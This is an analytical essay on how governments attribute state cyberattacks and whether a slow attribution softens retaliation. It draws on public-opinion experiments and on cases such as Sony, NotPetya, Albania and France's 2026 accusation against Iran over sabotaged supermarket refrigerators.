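Eichensehr reports that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands deny that international law requires them to publish the evidence for an attribution. Israel says disclosure is entirely up to the victim. In 2015, a UN group of government experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongdoing against other states, but its report was not binding.

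Eichensehr thinks the four Western governments correctly describe current law for cyberattacks below the level of an armed attack, but she wants the law to change. She proposes requiring a government that publicly accuses another state to release enough evidence for outsiders to check or corroborate the claim. She compares the amount to a preponderance of the evidence. The most serious accusations would need stronger proof, and governments could still keep an attribution private.

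She imagines a false accusation that nobody can disprove. The power fails in a large city, and the government quickly blames another state without showing any evidence. It then cites the accusation as proof that states treat power grids as legitimate targets, and attacks a grid itself. She argues that other countries could reject that reasoning more easily if they had agreed to disregard accusations made without evidence.

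Governments object that publishing evidence can expose their sources. Eichensehr replies that detailed American indictments and company reports show that governments can often release a lot of evidence safely. She accepts that her rule might reduce the number of public attributions, but prefers a few credible ones to many doubtful ones. Her argument is strong when a government intends to use an accusation to justify retaliation. It is weaker when the only good evidence comes from a valuable source, because the victim would have to choose between losing the source and staying silent about a real attack.

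Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the retaliating government. If it attributes an intrusion privately and then takes a countermeasure, other states may see only the countermeasure and regard it as the original offence.

A duty to publish evidence would probably lengthen the delay before public attribution, but it need not delay the government's internal conclusion. It also matters whether the evidence is published before or after retaliation. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony Pictures hack on 19 December 2014, it released so little evidence that some security experts openly doubted the claim. It gave more details 19 days later, on 7 January, but the United States had already imposed sanctions on 2 January. The additional evidence supported the original accusation. If outside experts had instead found a serious mistake in the accusation, the sanctions would already have been in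 place.

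## Whether delay lowers support for retaliation

A government's decision to wait depends partly on how long the public will keep wanting retaliation. If voters have lost interest by the time it names a culprit, it can respond mildly or not at all; otherwise, the delay has only postponed their demands. Survey experiments have tested parts of this, but most vary how sure the government is or who the attacker seems to be, not how long the delay lasts.

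Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, came closest to testing the delay itself. They asked members of the public whether they would support retaliation for an attack, and varied whether it was a cyberattack or a physical one, how much damage it did, when it was attributed and how certain the attribution was. One older theory predicts that support depends on the means of attack, so that people tolerate a cyberattack better than a bombing, and another predicts that it depends on the damage. Hedgecock and Sukin proposed that covertness, meaning late or uncertain attribution, matters most. They found that covertness did affect support for retaliation more than anything else they varied. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, so they found no evidence that damage mattered.

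Covertness combines two things that an official needs to keep apart. Suppose an experiment produced these results, which are invented:

| | Government sure of the culprit | Government unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit named within a week | 60% support retaliation | 40% |
| Culprit named after six months | 56% | 36% |

Suppose support is 24 points lower after a slow, doubtful attribution than after a quick, confident one, with doubt accounting for 20 of those points and delay for 4. Covertness would then matter a lot, but it would be badly wrong to cite that as a finding about delay. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) describe the effect of certainty in the real experiment as large. Ranking covertness first doesn't show how much delay adds to that effect, or whether delay lowers support at all.

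Questionnaires also can't reproduce the delay itself. Someone who reads that the government named the culprit months after the attack learns about both within a minute. Their answers can show what they think of a late accusation, perhaps that an old attack is no longer urgent, but not how they would feel after waiting for months.

### Late discovery and late attribution

Hedgecock and Sukin treat timing as a feature of the attribution, so their result is about culprits who are named late. An intrusion that the victim discovers late is a different case, because any public anger begins only when people hear about the intrusion and can't fade before then.

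The SolarWinds hack was discovered about nine months after the first tainted updates. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken soon after the disclosure. Asked which response they would most prefer, about 42% chose sanctions, 9% a public denunciation, 6% no response, and another 42% an offensive response, either a cyber operation or a physical attack. When the pollsters described a hypothetical Russian-sponsored break-in, carried out in person, that stole a large amount of personal data, more than two thirds wanted to retaliate.

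That gap may have little to do with the nine months, since it compares responses to a real digital theft with responses to an imaginary physical one. Many people had also barely noticed the real theft. Only 48% said they had seen some or a lot of news about it, and 39% of that group supported a cyber response, compared with 27% of the rest. The headline figure is also somewhat doubtful, because the same article reports that 59% of men and 40% of women chose one of the two offensive options, which would put the total near half unless the sample consisted mostly of women.

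Late discovery might still soften the reaction by changing what people think the intruder wanted. A co-authored survey chapter in Hedgecock's 2021 dissertation, *Deciphering the implications of state-sponsored cyber operations for IR theory*, lists perceived intent to cause harm, along with timing and certainty, as possible reasons the public reacts differently to cyber operations. An intruder who spends nine months in a network without breaking anything looks like a spy, but the official's intruder was in a power company's control systems, where the same behavior could look like preparation for sabotage.

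Other researchers disagree with Hedgecock and Sukin about how damage affects support for retaliation. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes a study by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which support for severe retaliation rose steadily as people judged the attack to be more severe, with no sharp line between mild and severe attacks. The studies used different attacks and asked different questions, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Anyone comparing quick and slow attributions in real cases should still account for how much damage each attack did.

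### Deniable attacks

The same two researchers, Sukin and Hedgecock, later ran an experiment on deniability with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), they report that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but retaliation less intense.

Each cadet read that an attacker had "just crossed the Somali border" and fought American forces in a coastal city, leaving four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians killed or wounded. The researchers randomly varied whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and whether the attack was armed or cyber. An armed attack by the Iranian army was the hardest to deny, and a cyberattack by the group with no named sponsor was the easiest. The cadets then chose whether they would most prefer a physical operation,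 a cyber operation, sanctions or no response, and could target either the insurgents or a state behind them.

Both of Sukin and Hedgecock's findings can be true because they measure escalation against the original attack and rank deniable attacks low in severity. For example, on a ten-step scale, a cyberattack by an unknown group might be at step 2, and a cadet might answer it at step 4. An open attack by the Iranian army might be at step 7, and he might answer it at step 6. Only the first response is an escalation, but the second does far more harm.

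They explain the pattern by the risk of escalating further. At high levels of escalation, each further step risks a disastrous reply, so a government has reason to be careful. At low levels, it can go up a step or two at acceptable risk to discourage the next attack, but has little reason to go further over a minor dispute.

Some of the pattern may come from how escalation is measured. If every cadet had chosen a response on step 5, whatever the attack, this would count as escalation after the attack on step 2 but not after the one on step 7. Deniability would then seem to provoke escalation even though it hadn't changed anyone's choice. The choice of target has a similar effect, since hitting insurgents counts as less intense than hitting Iran. Of the 245 cadets who read about the group with no named sponsor, 104 thought that no state supported it, so they had no obvious state to hit.

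The cadet study and the 2023 experiment can both be right, because they were about different questions. The 2023 experiment was about whether people support retaliation when the accusation is late or doubtful, and the cadet study was about how a response compares with the attack when the attacker has some political cover. Sukin and Hedgecock stress that cover is different from doubt. For example, Russia denied sending the unmarked soldiers in Ukraine, but hardly anyone doubted where they came from.

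The two samples also differ, since cadets are more hawkish than civilians. The cadet study can't show what a delay does, because the attack on US forces in Somalia had only just happened. The milder responses are the more useful finding for the official, because she cares more about how much harm a mistaken retaliation would do than about whether it fits political scientists' definition of escalation.

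Bloch and McManus tested denial more directly. In three experiments with samples representing the US public, they described an attack on American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf by Iran or Qatar. All participants saw evidence of who was responsible. Some read that the country had admitted the attack, and others that it had denied responsibility. The denial reduced support for escalation even though the evidence contradicted it.

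They found signs of three reasons. Some people believed the denial or became less sure. Some thought an attack nobody had admitted did less harm to their country's reputation because it was not an open challenge. Others felt less insulted. Doubt and reputation had the most consistent effects. An earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon, in which Russia was behind an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between admission and denial, so the effect may depend on the scenario.

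The reasons concerning reputation and insult suggest that delay could restrain retaliation without calming anyone. While the power company's intruder is publicly unidentified, no foreign leader has openly challenged the government, so the minister can stay silent without appearing to back down. This could last for months, but it would end quickly if the attacker boasted about the intrusion.

### How sure the public wants to be

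The best evidence on the effect of doubt about who attacked comes from a survey of 2,025 Americans. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) used a discrete-choice experiment, which presents people with pairs of options that differ in several ways at once and infers from their choices how much each feature matters. *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, an article from Shandler's university, Georgia Tech, gives an example in which intelligence agencies are 70% sure that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% sure that Britain did in the other. The scenarios also differed in the proposed retaliation and the chance of escalation. Participants said whether to retaliate, and against whom.

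Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker's identity fell. The researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60% certainty, though it varied with the suspect. At 50% certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was a rival or an ally mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

Under the official's rule, a 60% threshold is right for someone who thinks punishing the wrong country does 1.5 times as much harm as punishing the right one does good. Her own threshold is 80%, so if her investigators are 75% sure, much of the public may back a strike that she should advise against. The comparison is rough because the 60% is an average over different kinds of response.

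This experiment also gives a reason to doubt that delay restrains retaliation, because certainty grows during a successful investigation. If a government is 45% sure in the first week and 90% sure in the fifth month, retaliation may become more popular over that time. In the invented table above, support is 40% if the government names a culprit quickly while still unsure, and 56% if it waits six months and becomes sure. The delay alone lowers support by 4 points, but the extra certainty raises it by 20.

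Doubt about who carried out an attack therefore lowers public support for retaliation only while the doubt lasts. This is a good reason to wait, because support for punishing a country should grow with the evidence against it. But a government that expects a long investigation to help it avoid retaliating may face the most pressure to retaliate when it announces the result.

The survey simplifies certainty by giving respondents a percentage. Governments seldom attach percentages to their accusations, and many voters would not believe the figure if they did. Bloch and McManus point out that people who distrust the government or the media may reject good evidence, and that others reject it because they dislike military action or like the accused country. Support might therefore rise more slowly in real life than in the experiment as the evidence gets stronger.

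### Anger before anyone knows the culprit

If delay lowers support for retaliation because people cool down, anger must be driving that support. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tested whether it does with 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, 1,848 of whom were in the main experiment. Participants watched professionally made news reports of a cyber or conventional terrorist attack on a railway, which either killed people or didn't.

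When nobody died, people who saw a cyberattack supported military retaliation much less than those who saw a conventional attack, but support was equally high for both if the attack was deadly. Anger explained the link between seeing an attack and wanting to retaliate, while anxiety and feeling threatened did not.

If anger drives support for retaliation, a long wait might lower that support by reducing anger. But Shandler and colleagues also draw on research into displaced aggression, in which angry people support punishing somebody who resembles the offender or is only loosely connected with the offence. People who don't know the culprit may stay just as angry but be less exact about whom they want punished. Shandler and colleagues used this research to justify their hypothesis and did not test this possibility by withholding the culprit's identity for a time.

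Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, think anger affects the attribution itself. In their account, an angry person feels certain, wants somebody to blame and dismisses evidence that points elsewhere. They told participants about a major terrorist attack that an invented foreign group had probably carried out, though it hadn't claimed responsibility. Some read that the attack had hit their own country, while others read otherwise identical information about an attack on a different country. People whose own country was the victim were more likely to blame the group confidently, and their greater anger explained part of the difference.

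The experiment randomly assigned the victim, but it did not randomly assign how angry people felt. Reading about an attack on one's own country may also produce loyalty to the government or a wish to seem decisive, and either could make people blame the suspect more confidently. The evidence that anger explains the effect is therefore weaker than the evidence that victims are quicker to blame. The attack in the experiment was also a major act of terrorism, which probably makes people angrier than an intrusion that hasn't yet cut off the electricity.

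Still, the finding is a problem for the official. Jardine and colleagues found that people hold back when they are told there is doubt, but Pischedda and colleagues suggest that people under attack may feel certain even after hearing about it. The evidence is weakest in the first days after an intrusion, which is probably also when anger makes people least likely to notice its weakness. If anger does fade, the main benefit may be that people become more willing to consider another suspect, whether or not they want less punishment.

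### Who gets the blame in the meantime

People can blame somebody for a cyberattack before the government does. Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty just after an attack makes people rely on the interpretations of a few politicians and other prominent figures, and blame familiar enemies. Over time, he thinks, this encourages conspiracy theories and makes it harder for voters to hold the government to account. Citizens may not know whether an attack happened at all. Shandler mentions an incident at a Florida water plant that the press reported as a major cyberattack but turned out to be an employee's mistake.

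Results from two of the experiments fit this argument. In one, participants tended to lean toward retaliating against China at a level of certainty that wouldn't be enough for Britain. In the other, by Sukin and Hedgecock, 141 of the 245 cadets who read about the insurgent group with no named sponsor guessed that a state was behind it. Iran was the most common answer, with 44, followed by China with 29 and Russia with 20. These three American rivals received about two thirds of the guesses, although the description of the attack named none of them.

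People can blame a rival without being prejudiced, since rivals have more reason to attack and so are often the best first guess. They may also follow the official's rule and demand more evidence against an ally because a mistake would do more harm. The China result could reflect these motives or bias. Blaming a rival is clearly an error only when people keep doing it after the evidence points away from the rival, and neither experiment gave people such evidence.

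Even so, Schulzke's argument suggests that people form opinions during a delay. If the minister's government says nothing for four months, voters may get used to the idea that the rival did it. If the investigation then clears the rival, the minister has to persuade them to give up a belief they have held for months. She could reduce the problem by saying early on what the investigators don't yet know, and by publicly correcting colleagues who guess.

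### Whether a pause cools anger

Economists can use the ultimatum game to study how a delay affects punishment. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer. In a delayed version, the second player has to wait before answering. If players accept more low offers after waiting, the delay has probably either reduced their desire to punish or given them time to consider the money they would lose.

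Unlike the victim of an intrusion, the player in the game knows from the start who is responsible, in this case for the insulting offer. The wait therefore comes after the player has someone to blame, whereas an attribution delay comes before. The game is closer to the situation of a government that has already named the culprit and is drafting sanctions. To imitate an attribution delay, an experimenter would have to hide who made the offer until the end of the wait, when the player's anger might return.

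The result can't be scaled up from minutes to months either. If anger over a low offer halved every ten minutes, less than a thousandth of it would be left after two hours. At that rate, nobody would still want revenge the morning after a terrorist attack, yet the United States went to war in Afghanistan weeks after 11 September 2001. Loss of life explains part of the difference, but so does what happens during the wait. News reports repeat the story, politicians make speeches, and engineers find more victims, while nothing similar happens to a player waiting in a laboratory.

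Experiments that make participants pause before deciding can show that a first impulse to punish may be short-lived, which is a good reason for a minister not to decide on the first evening. But they can't predict how angry the public will be four months later.

A better test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could show everyone one of Shandler's news reports, then name the culprit to some immediately, to others after a week and to the rest after three months, with the same stated certainty each time. They would measure anger just before and just after the naming. If anger had faded and stayed low, that would be evidence that delay contributes somewhat to restraint, but if it rose again once people knew whom to blame, delay would only have postponed it. Some participants should also receive reminders during the wait, because serious intrusions stay in the news. Even this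 test would probably understate the anger a real attack causes, since participants would know that a simulated railway attack hadn't hurt anyone.

### From the public to ministers

Leaders decide whether to retaliate, so public opinion matters only as far as it influences them. Bloch and McManus cite surveys of political elites in democracies which show that public opinion guides the elites' views on foreign policy. They add that leaders sometimes hide evidence of covert attacks, which suggests that leaders fear the public's reaction.

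Leaders also know more than the public, so Bloch and McManus expect them to feel less doubt but to care at least as much about insults and the country's reputation. If so, doubt would restrain leaders less than the public, but an unclaimed attack would still let them save face. The prediction is reasonable, but it comes from experiments on ordinary Americans.

The cadets are closer to the people who carry out retaliation, since most of them will become army officers. Lieutenants help choose targets in the field, but they don't decide whether to bomb a country over an intrusion at a power company. More senior officers may be more careful. Sukin and Hedgecock mention a war game at the US Naval War College in which officers chose their cyber strategies cautiously because they feared the enemy's retaliation. Survey respondents face no retaliation, and they don't risk their jobs if they choose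 to attack an innocent target.

Anger also doesn't always make leaders act on weak evidence. Pischedda and colleagues recount that two American presidents declined to retaliate for the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole because they lacked firm proof of who was responsible. This doesn't refute the experiment, which measured blame rather than retaliation, because a president can be privately convinced and still want evidence that would convince others.

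Governments choose when to accuse an attacker, which is the hardest thing to reproduce in a survey experiment, where the researcher sets the delay at random. Hedgecock's dissertation argues that the attribution problem gives a government discretion over when and how much to tell the public, which helps it control escalation and political damage at home but makes it harder to deter attackers through punishment. To avoid a confrontation, a minister can hold back the accusation until people have lost interest, or make it while they are still furious if a confrontation is the aim. Slow accusations would then be followed by mild responses because the minister wanted to avoid a confrontation from the start, even if the delay hadn't made anybody less angry.

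## What governments did after quick and slow attributions

Real cases are harder to interpret than survey experiments, but the ministers involved were deciding about actual sanctions and air strikes.

The table lists eight cases from the quickest accusation to the slowest. The delay runs from the day the attack became obvious to the formal accusation by the governments whose response the table gives. For the DNC hack, it starts on the day the public learned of the attack. The response is the first public step that went beyond a protest or condemnation.

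| Case | Start | Accusation | Delay | First response beyond a protest | Time from accusation to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas cyber unit | 4–5 May 2019 | 5 May 2019 | about a day | Israeli air strike | none, Israel announced both together |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | 25 days | US sanctions | 14 days |
| French refrigerators | 12 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 28 days | French request for arrest warrants | same day |
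| Albania | 15 July 2022 | 7 September 2022 | 54 days | Albania cut relations with Iran | same day |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 days | no separate penalty at the time | – |
| DNC | 14 June 2016 | 7 October 2016 | 115 days | US expulsions and sanctions | 83 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 18 December 2017 | 220 days | US charges and sanctions against one programmer | 262 days |
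| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 | 233 days | US sanctions | 28 days |

Other reasonable choices would change some of these figures. The WannaCry delay is 221 days if the count ends with the White House briefing on 19 December instead of the previous evening's newspaper article, in which White House adviser Tom Bossert named North Korea. The choice of government matters much more for NotPetya. It is the slowest case if the count ends when Britain and the United States blamed Russia, but Ukraine's security service had done so on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack, which would make it one of the quickest. In Albania, the FBI found that the intruders had got in about 14 months before they did any visible damage, so the delay would be about 16 months if counted from first entry.

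### The quicker accusations

Hackers wiped Sony Pictures' computers and published its e-mails, apparently because the studio was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. On the day the FBI blamed North Korea, President Obama promised a proportional response. He called the attack "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war. The sanctions came quickly, two weeks later, but were rather light. They hit three organisations that were already under American sanctions and ten people whom officials didn't accuse of taking part in the hack.

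The table lists only public responses, and the United States may also have responded in secret. North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours on 22 December, and the United States has never said whether it was involved.

Albania went much further. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran’s Cyberattack Against Albania* (2022) reports that the attack destroyed government data and disrupted public services, and that American investigators had been helping in the country for weeks. Prime Minister Edi Rama accused Iran and broke off relations in the same announcement, giving Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. Two days later the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. Albania considered asking its NATO allies to treat the cyberattack as an attack on all of them, but decided against it.

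Within days, hackers attacked the Albanian police's computers. The FBI and CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, judged that Iran had probably done this in retaliation for the accusation and the break in relations. This second attack came even though Albania had accused the right country and used no force.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. The European Union, Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia 75 days later but imposed no separate penalty for the attack that day. By then they had frozen much of Russia's foreign reserves and were sending weapons to Ukraine, so one more sanction would have made little difference to Russia.

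### The slower accusations

After the DNC hack, Obama warned Vladimir Putin privately in September 2016, a month before the public accusation. His officials worried that retaliating before the November election would provoke Russia into tampering with the voting, and that it would look like an attempt to help Hillary Clinton. On 29 December the United States expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and sanctioned the GRU and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The expulsions were partly a response to the harassment of American diplomats in Moscow. Still, the administration acted more harshly 198 days after the hack became public than at any earlier point, which suggests its wish to retaliate had not been fading all that time.

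WannaCry did far more visible damage than the Sony hack but drew a weaker response. At the December 2017 briefing, Bossert said that Washington had little room left to increase pressure on North Korea. The next public step was a criminal case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Prosecutors filed it under seal on 8 June 2018, four days before President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, and made it public on 6 September, when the Treasury also sanctioned Park and his employer. The case also covered the Sony hack, so that attack drew one US response after 39 days and another after almost four years.

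The White House promised "international consequences" when it blamed Russia for NotPetya. The United States imposed sanctions 28 days later, but they were also a response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election and its intrusions at energy companies, and Congress had been pressing for them since the previous summer. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the package was for NotPetya.

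### The refrigerators in France

The newest case began on the night of 11 October 2026, more than seven months into the US-Israeli war with Iran, when attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites across France. The Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month’s cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but they also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. At least 15 fires broke out. The supermarket chain Intermarché put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

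Jones (2026) reports in *France attributes grocery hacks to Iran-backed threat actors* that the attackers also targeted Schneider Electric equipment at small hydroelectric plants. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described the effects there as moderate.

Experts thought the attack had been easy, because several units were obsolete or ran outdated software. That left many possible culprits, and people speculated about Russia's suspected sabotage campaign in Europe, the Iran war and the spread of AI-powered attacks. But according to The Straits Times, Microsoft had privately linked the attack to Iran at least two weeks before France's announcement, or by about 26 October. France may have reached its own conclusion by then, so its ministers may have lacked a culprit for at most half of the 28 days.

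On 9 November the French foreign ministry formally accused Iran. A joint report by ANSSI and the intelligence services blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which answers to Iran's supreme leader. Investigators had connected the unit to the servers used in the sabotage, matched the intrusion to the unit's earlier work, and found traces of Farsi. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) also reports a link to a propaganda outlet. Shortly before the attack, a group calling itself "Cyber Isnaad Front" had released a video with a taunt in French.

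The Farsi would be easy to fake, but a match with the unit's servers and habits would be harder. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reports that Shahid Kaveh had already broken into Israeli-made industrial controllers in several American states in 2023 and 2024. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, thinks another state could have hired the unit, because the choice of targets looked more Russian to her. If she is right, France has named the hackers but perhaps not everyone behind the attack. Iran denied any involvement and blamed French mismanagement.

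### What France has done since

France used the milder responses first. On the day of the accusation, the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation and asked for international arrest warrants for three men, according to the Irish Times, or two, according to Boursorama's *La France fourbit sa riposte contre l'Iran après la cyberattaque* (2026). The next morning the foreign ministry summoned Iran's ambassador. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said France would take whatever measures it judged proportionate and necessary, including some it wouldn't disclose.

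On 16 November Barrot took his evidence to a meeting of EU foreign ministers and asked for sanctions within a month. He said he had the support of a "vast majority" of member states and expected approval on 14 December, according to The Times of Israel's *France says it expects EU to issue sanctions on Iran in December*. The decision has to be unanimous, so a vast majority isn't enough. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, confirmed that sanctions were in preparation but gave no date, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026).

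The EU had apparently not adopted the sanctions by early December. If it adopts them on 14 December, they will come 63 days after the attack, compared with 37 months for NotPetya. They may have little effect on the three suspects, since two of them have been under American sanctions since 2024.

Another dispute helps show how much the delay affected France's behaviour. On 19 July 2026, Iranian security agents attacked two employees of the French embassy in Iran. France protested two days later (French Foreign Ministry, *Summoning of the Islamic Republic of Iran’s chargé d’affaires in France*, 2026). It didn't have to trace any servers, yet it expelled two Iranian embassy employees only on 19 August (French Foreign Ministry, *Expulsion of two employees of the Iranian Embassy in France*, 2026). That was 31 days after the attack, slightly longer than France took to accuse Iran over the refrigerators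 and request arrest warrants. A French response that goes beyond a protest may take about a month whether or not investigators have to find the culprit first.

In the other dispute, France accused Russia's FSB on 13 July of having spied on the e-mail accounts of the French armed forces ministry since 2017 (French Foreign Ministry, *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France*, 2026). Four days later, it summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires (French Foreign Ministry, *Summoning of the chargé d'affaires of the Russian Federation's embassy in France*, 2026). The case is weak evidence that slow attribution leads to mild responses, even though France made only a formal protest after a delay of about nine years. The FSB was stealing information, which governments rarely punish severely even when they catch the spy at once.

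### The second wave

In the early hours of 2 November, a week before France accused Iran, hackers set supermarket freezers elsewhere in Europe to 50°C. The attacks hit more than 100 establishments in at least ten countries, including Belgium, Sweden, Ireland, Estonia and Finland. About 40 belonged to the Delhaize chain in Belgium and Luxembourg. Hackers also interfered with refrigerators at French blood banks, where staff moved some of the blood in time.

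Sweden Herald's *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026) reported on 4 November that two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, had claimed these attacks in a video. The groups published what they said was a sample of login details for staff and customers of Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controls. But their Telegram channels soon vanished, according to Cybernews' *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*. The researcher who passed on the claim wondered whether the groups were just taking credit after the press had suspected them.

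France's accusation covers only the October attack. By 25 November, 23 days after the second wave, no government had blamed anyone for it. If the IRGC carried out both waves, it struck again before the accusation. An earlier accusation might not have stopped the second wave, because the targets would still have been vulnerable. Cybernews reports that about 13,000 refrigeration systems in Europe were still running vulnerable software.

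The United States has been even slower to accuse anyone of a similar attack. In August, refrigerators and freezers overheated at shops on American military bases (six, according to Food Processing). American officials suspected Iran, but by 9 November the Pentagon hadn't publicly confirmed that these were cyberattacks, Montana Public Radio reported. The United States was already at war with Iran, so a general unwillingness to confront it can't explain the silence. An accusation over spoiled food might have added little to the war, or the investigators might not have been sure.

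### An air strike within a day

Israel's bombing of the building that it said housed Hamas's hackers is the only military response in the table, and by far the fastest. The Israeli army said it had blocked an attempted cyberattack and then struck the people behind it. It published very little about what the attackers had tried to do.

Israel and armed groups in Gaza were in the middle of two days of heavy fighting, with the groups firing hundreds of rockets and Israeli aircraft already hitting targets across Gaza. The bombing therefore needed no separate decision to go to war and added little risk of starting one. Israel presumably knew about the unit beforehand, so it might have bombed the building that weekend even without a cyberattack.

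This makes it better evidence that a government can attribute and retaliate almost at once when it already watches the suspect closely and has aircraft in the air. It is a poor example of an angry government reacting to a quick attribution. As in Solar Sunrise, the official can't count on slow preparations to give her investigators time if her country's forces are already close to the suspect.

### Whether the response varied with the delay

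Quicker accusations weren't followed by noticeably harsher responses. This comparison covers three quicker cases and three slower ones, and leaves out France, whose response isn't finished, and Israel, which was already fighting. A reasonable ranking of the responses, from 6 for the harshest to 1 for the mildest, is Albania (6), DNC (5), NotPetya (4), Sony (3), WannaCry (2) and Viasat (1). The quicker cases then total 10 and the slower ones 11. Ranking the Sony sanctions as harsher than the NotPetya ones would reverse those totals.

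Six cases are too few to show much about whether delay affects retaliation. There are 20 ways to split six cases into two groups of three, so even if delay had no effect, the three quicker cases would have the three harshest responses one time in 20 by chance. That pattern would have been only moderately convincing evidence of an effect, and the actual result was about as far from it as possible.

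The cases also aren't independent. The United States took part in the accusation or the response in all six, and WannaCry and NotPetya happened within seven weeks of each other, under the same president. All six are famous and have a named culprit, so the table leaves out intrusions where the government never accused anyone. Delay might have restrained governments most in those cases.

The cases do rule out some simple claims. The United States still expelled 35 officials after a delay of almost four months and imposed sanctions after a delay of almost eight. Naming a culprit within a month did not lead to military force over Sony or, so far, over the refrigerators.

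The last column of the table shows a faint pattern of quicker attributions being followed by quicker responses. Among the five older cases with a separate response, the two attributed more quickly had one within two weeks of the accusation, while the other three took 28, 83 and 262 days. Viasat does not fit the pattern, because its separate response never came. The pattern in the other cases may arise because a case that has the president's attention gets more investigators and quicker decisions about sanctions, which shortens both intervals without either causing the other.

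### Damage

The financial harm an attack did is a poor guide to how strongly governments responded in these cases, although harm is an obvious alternative to attribution time as an explanation. The harshest American response in the table followed the DNC hack, which damaged no systems, even though NotPetya cost about $10 billion by an American estimate and WannaCry disrupted British hospitals.

Damage to a country's politics fits the responses better. The DNC hack involved an election, and the Albanian one stopped a government from serving its citizens. But it is easy to label an attack politically important after seeing a furious response. A fair test would have someone rate each attack's political importance without knowing how the victim responded.

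EuRepoC finds that political responses don't become steadily more common as incidents become more intense. The category includes ministers' statements as well as sanctions, so it mainly measures whether governments reacted rather than how severely. Even so, the finding suggests that damage alone doesn't determine whether governments respond.

One possible reason is that many of the most intense cyberattacks happen during wars, when governments have more urgent things to respond to. The Viasat attack would be an example. Another is that a mild intrusion into a parliament's e-mail offends the people who decide whether to respond. EuRepoC's result doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't test the effect of delay.

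An analyst testing how delay affects retaliation has to allow for damage. A formula that assumes each extra degree of damage adds the same amount of response would get this wrong. It is safer to compare a quickly attributed attack with a slowly attributed one that did similar harm to a similar target. The table has one fairly good pair, WannaCry and NotPetya, but their delays differ by only 13 days.

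### Old enemies and the fear of escalation

Existing hostility can make a government more willing to punish the culprit, but it may also mean that the government has already used most of its punishments. Bossert made that complaint about North Korea, and it probably explains the response to Viasat too. Hostility had the opposite effect in Albania, which had already expelled Iranian diplomats in 2018 and 2020 and was sheltering an Iranian opposition group that Tehran wanted to destroy. Albania therefore had little to lose by taking the dramatic step of cutting relations with Iran.

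The EU's relations with Iran were also bad well before the refrigerator attack. In February 2026 it put the IRGC on its terrorist list over the repression of protests, and it later added sanctions over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Kallas could therefore extend an existing policy, so it is hard to tell how much harsher the attack has made Europe's policy toward Iran.

An older French case shows the effect of politics more clearly. In January 2023, hackers announced that they had stolen the personal details of more than 200,000 customers of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. About a month later, Microsoft blamed the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft Says Iranians Hacked France's Charlie Hebdo*. The EU sanctioned the company in March 2026, about 38 months after the hack, as the French Foreign Ministry's *The EU sanctions several private cyber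 offensive ecosystem actors* (2026) reports. Microsoft's accusation had been public for most of that time, so slow forensics can't explain most of the delay. The EU also cited the company's activities around the 2024 Paris Olympics, which account for part of the delay.

Even after those sanctions, the EU's cyber regime covered only 19 people and seven entities, according to Help Net Security's *EU sanctions Chinese company behind 65,000-device hack* (2026), though it had existed for almost seven years. The EU has used the regime so rarely that a lack of sanctions after a slow attribution is normal, and is only weak evidence that the delay had an effect.

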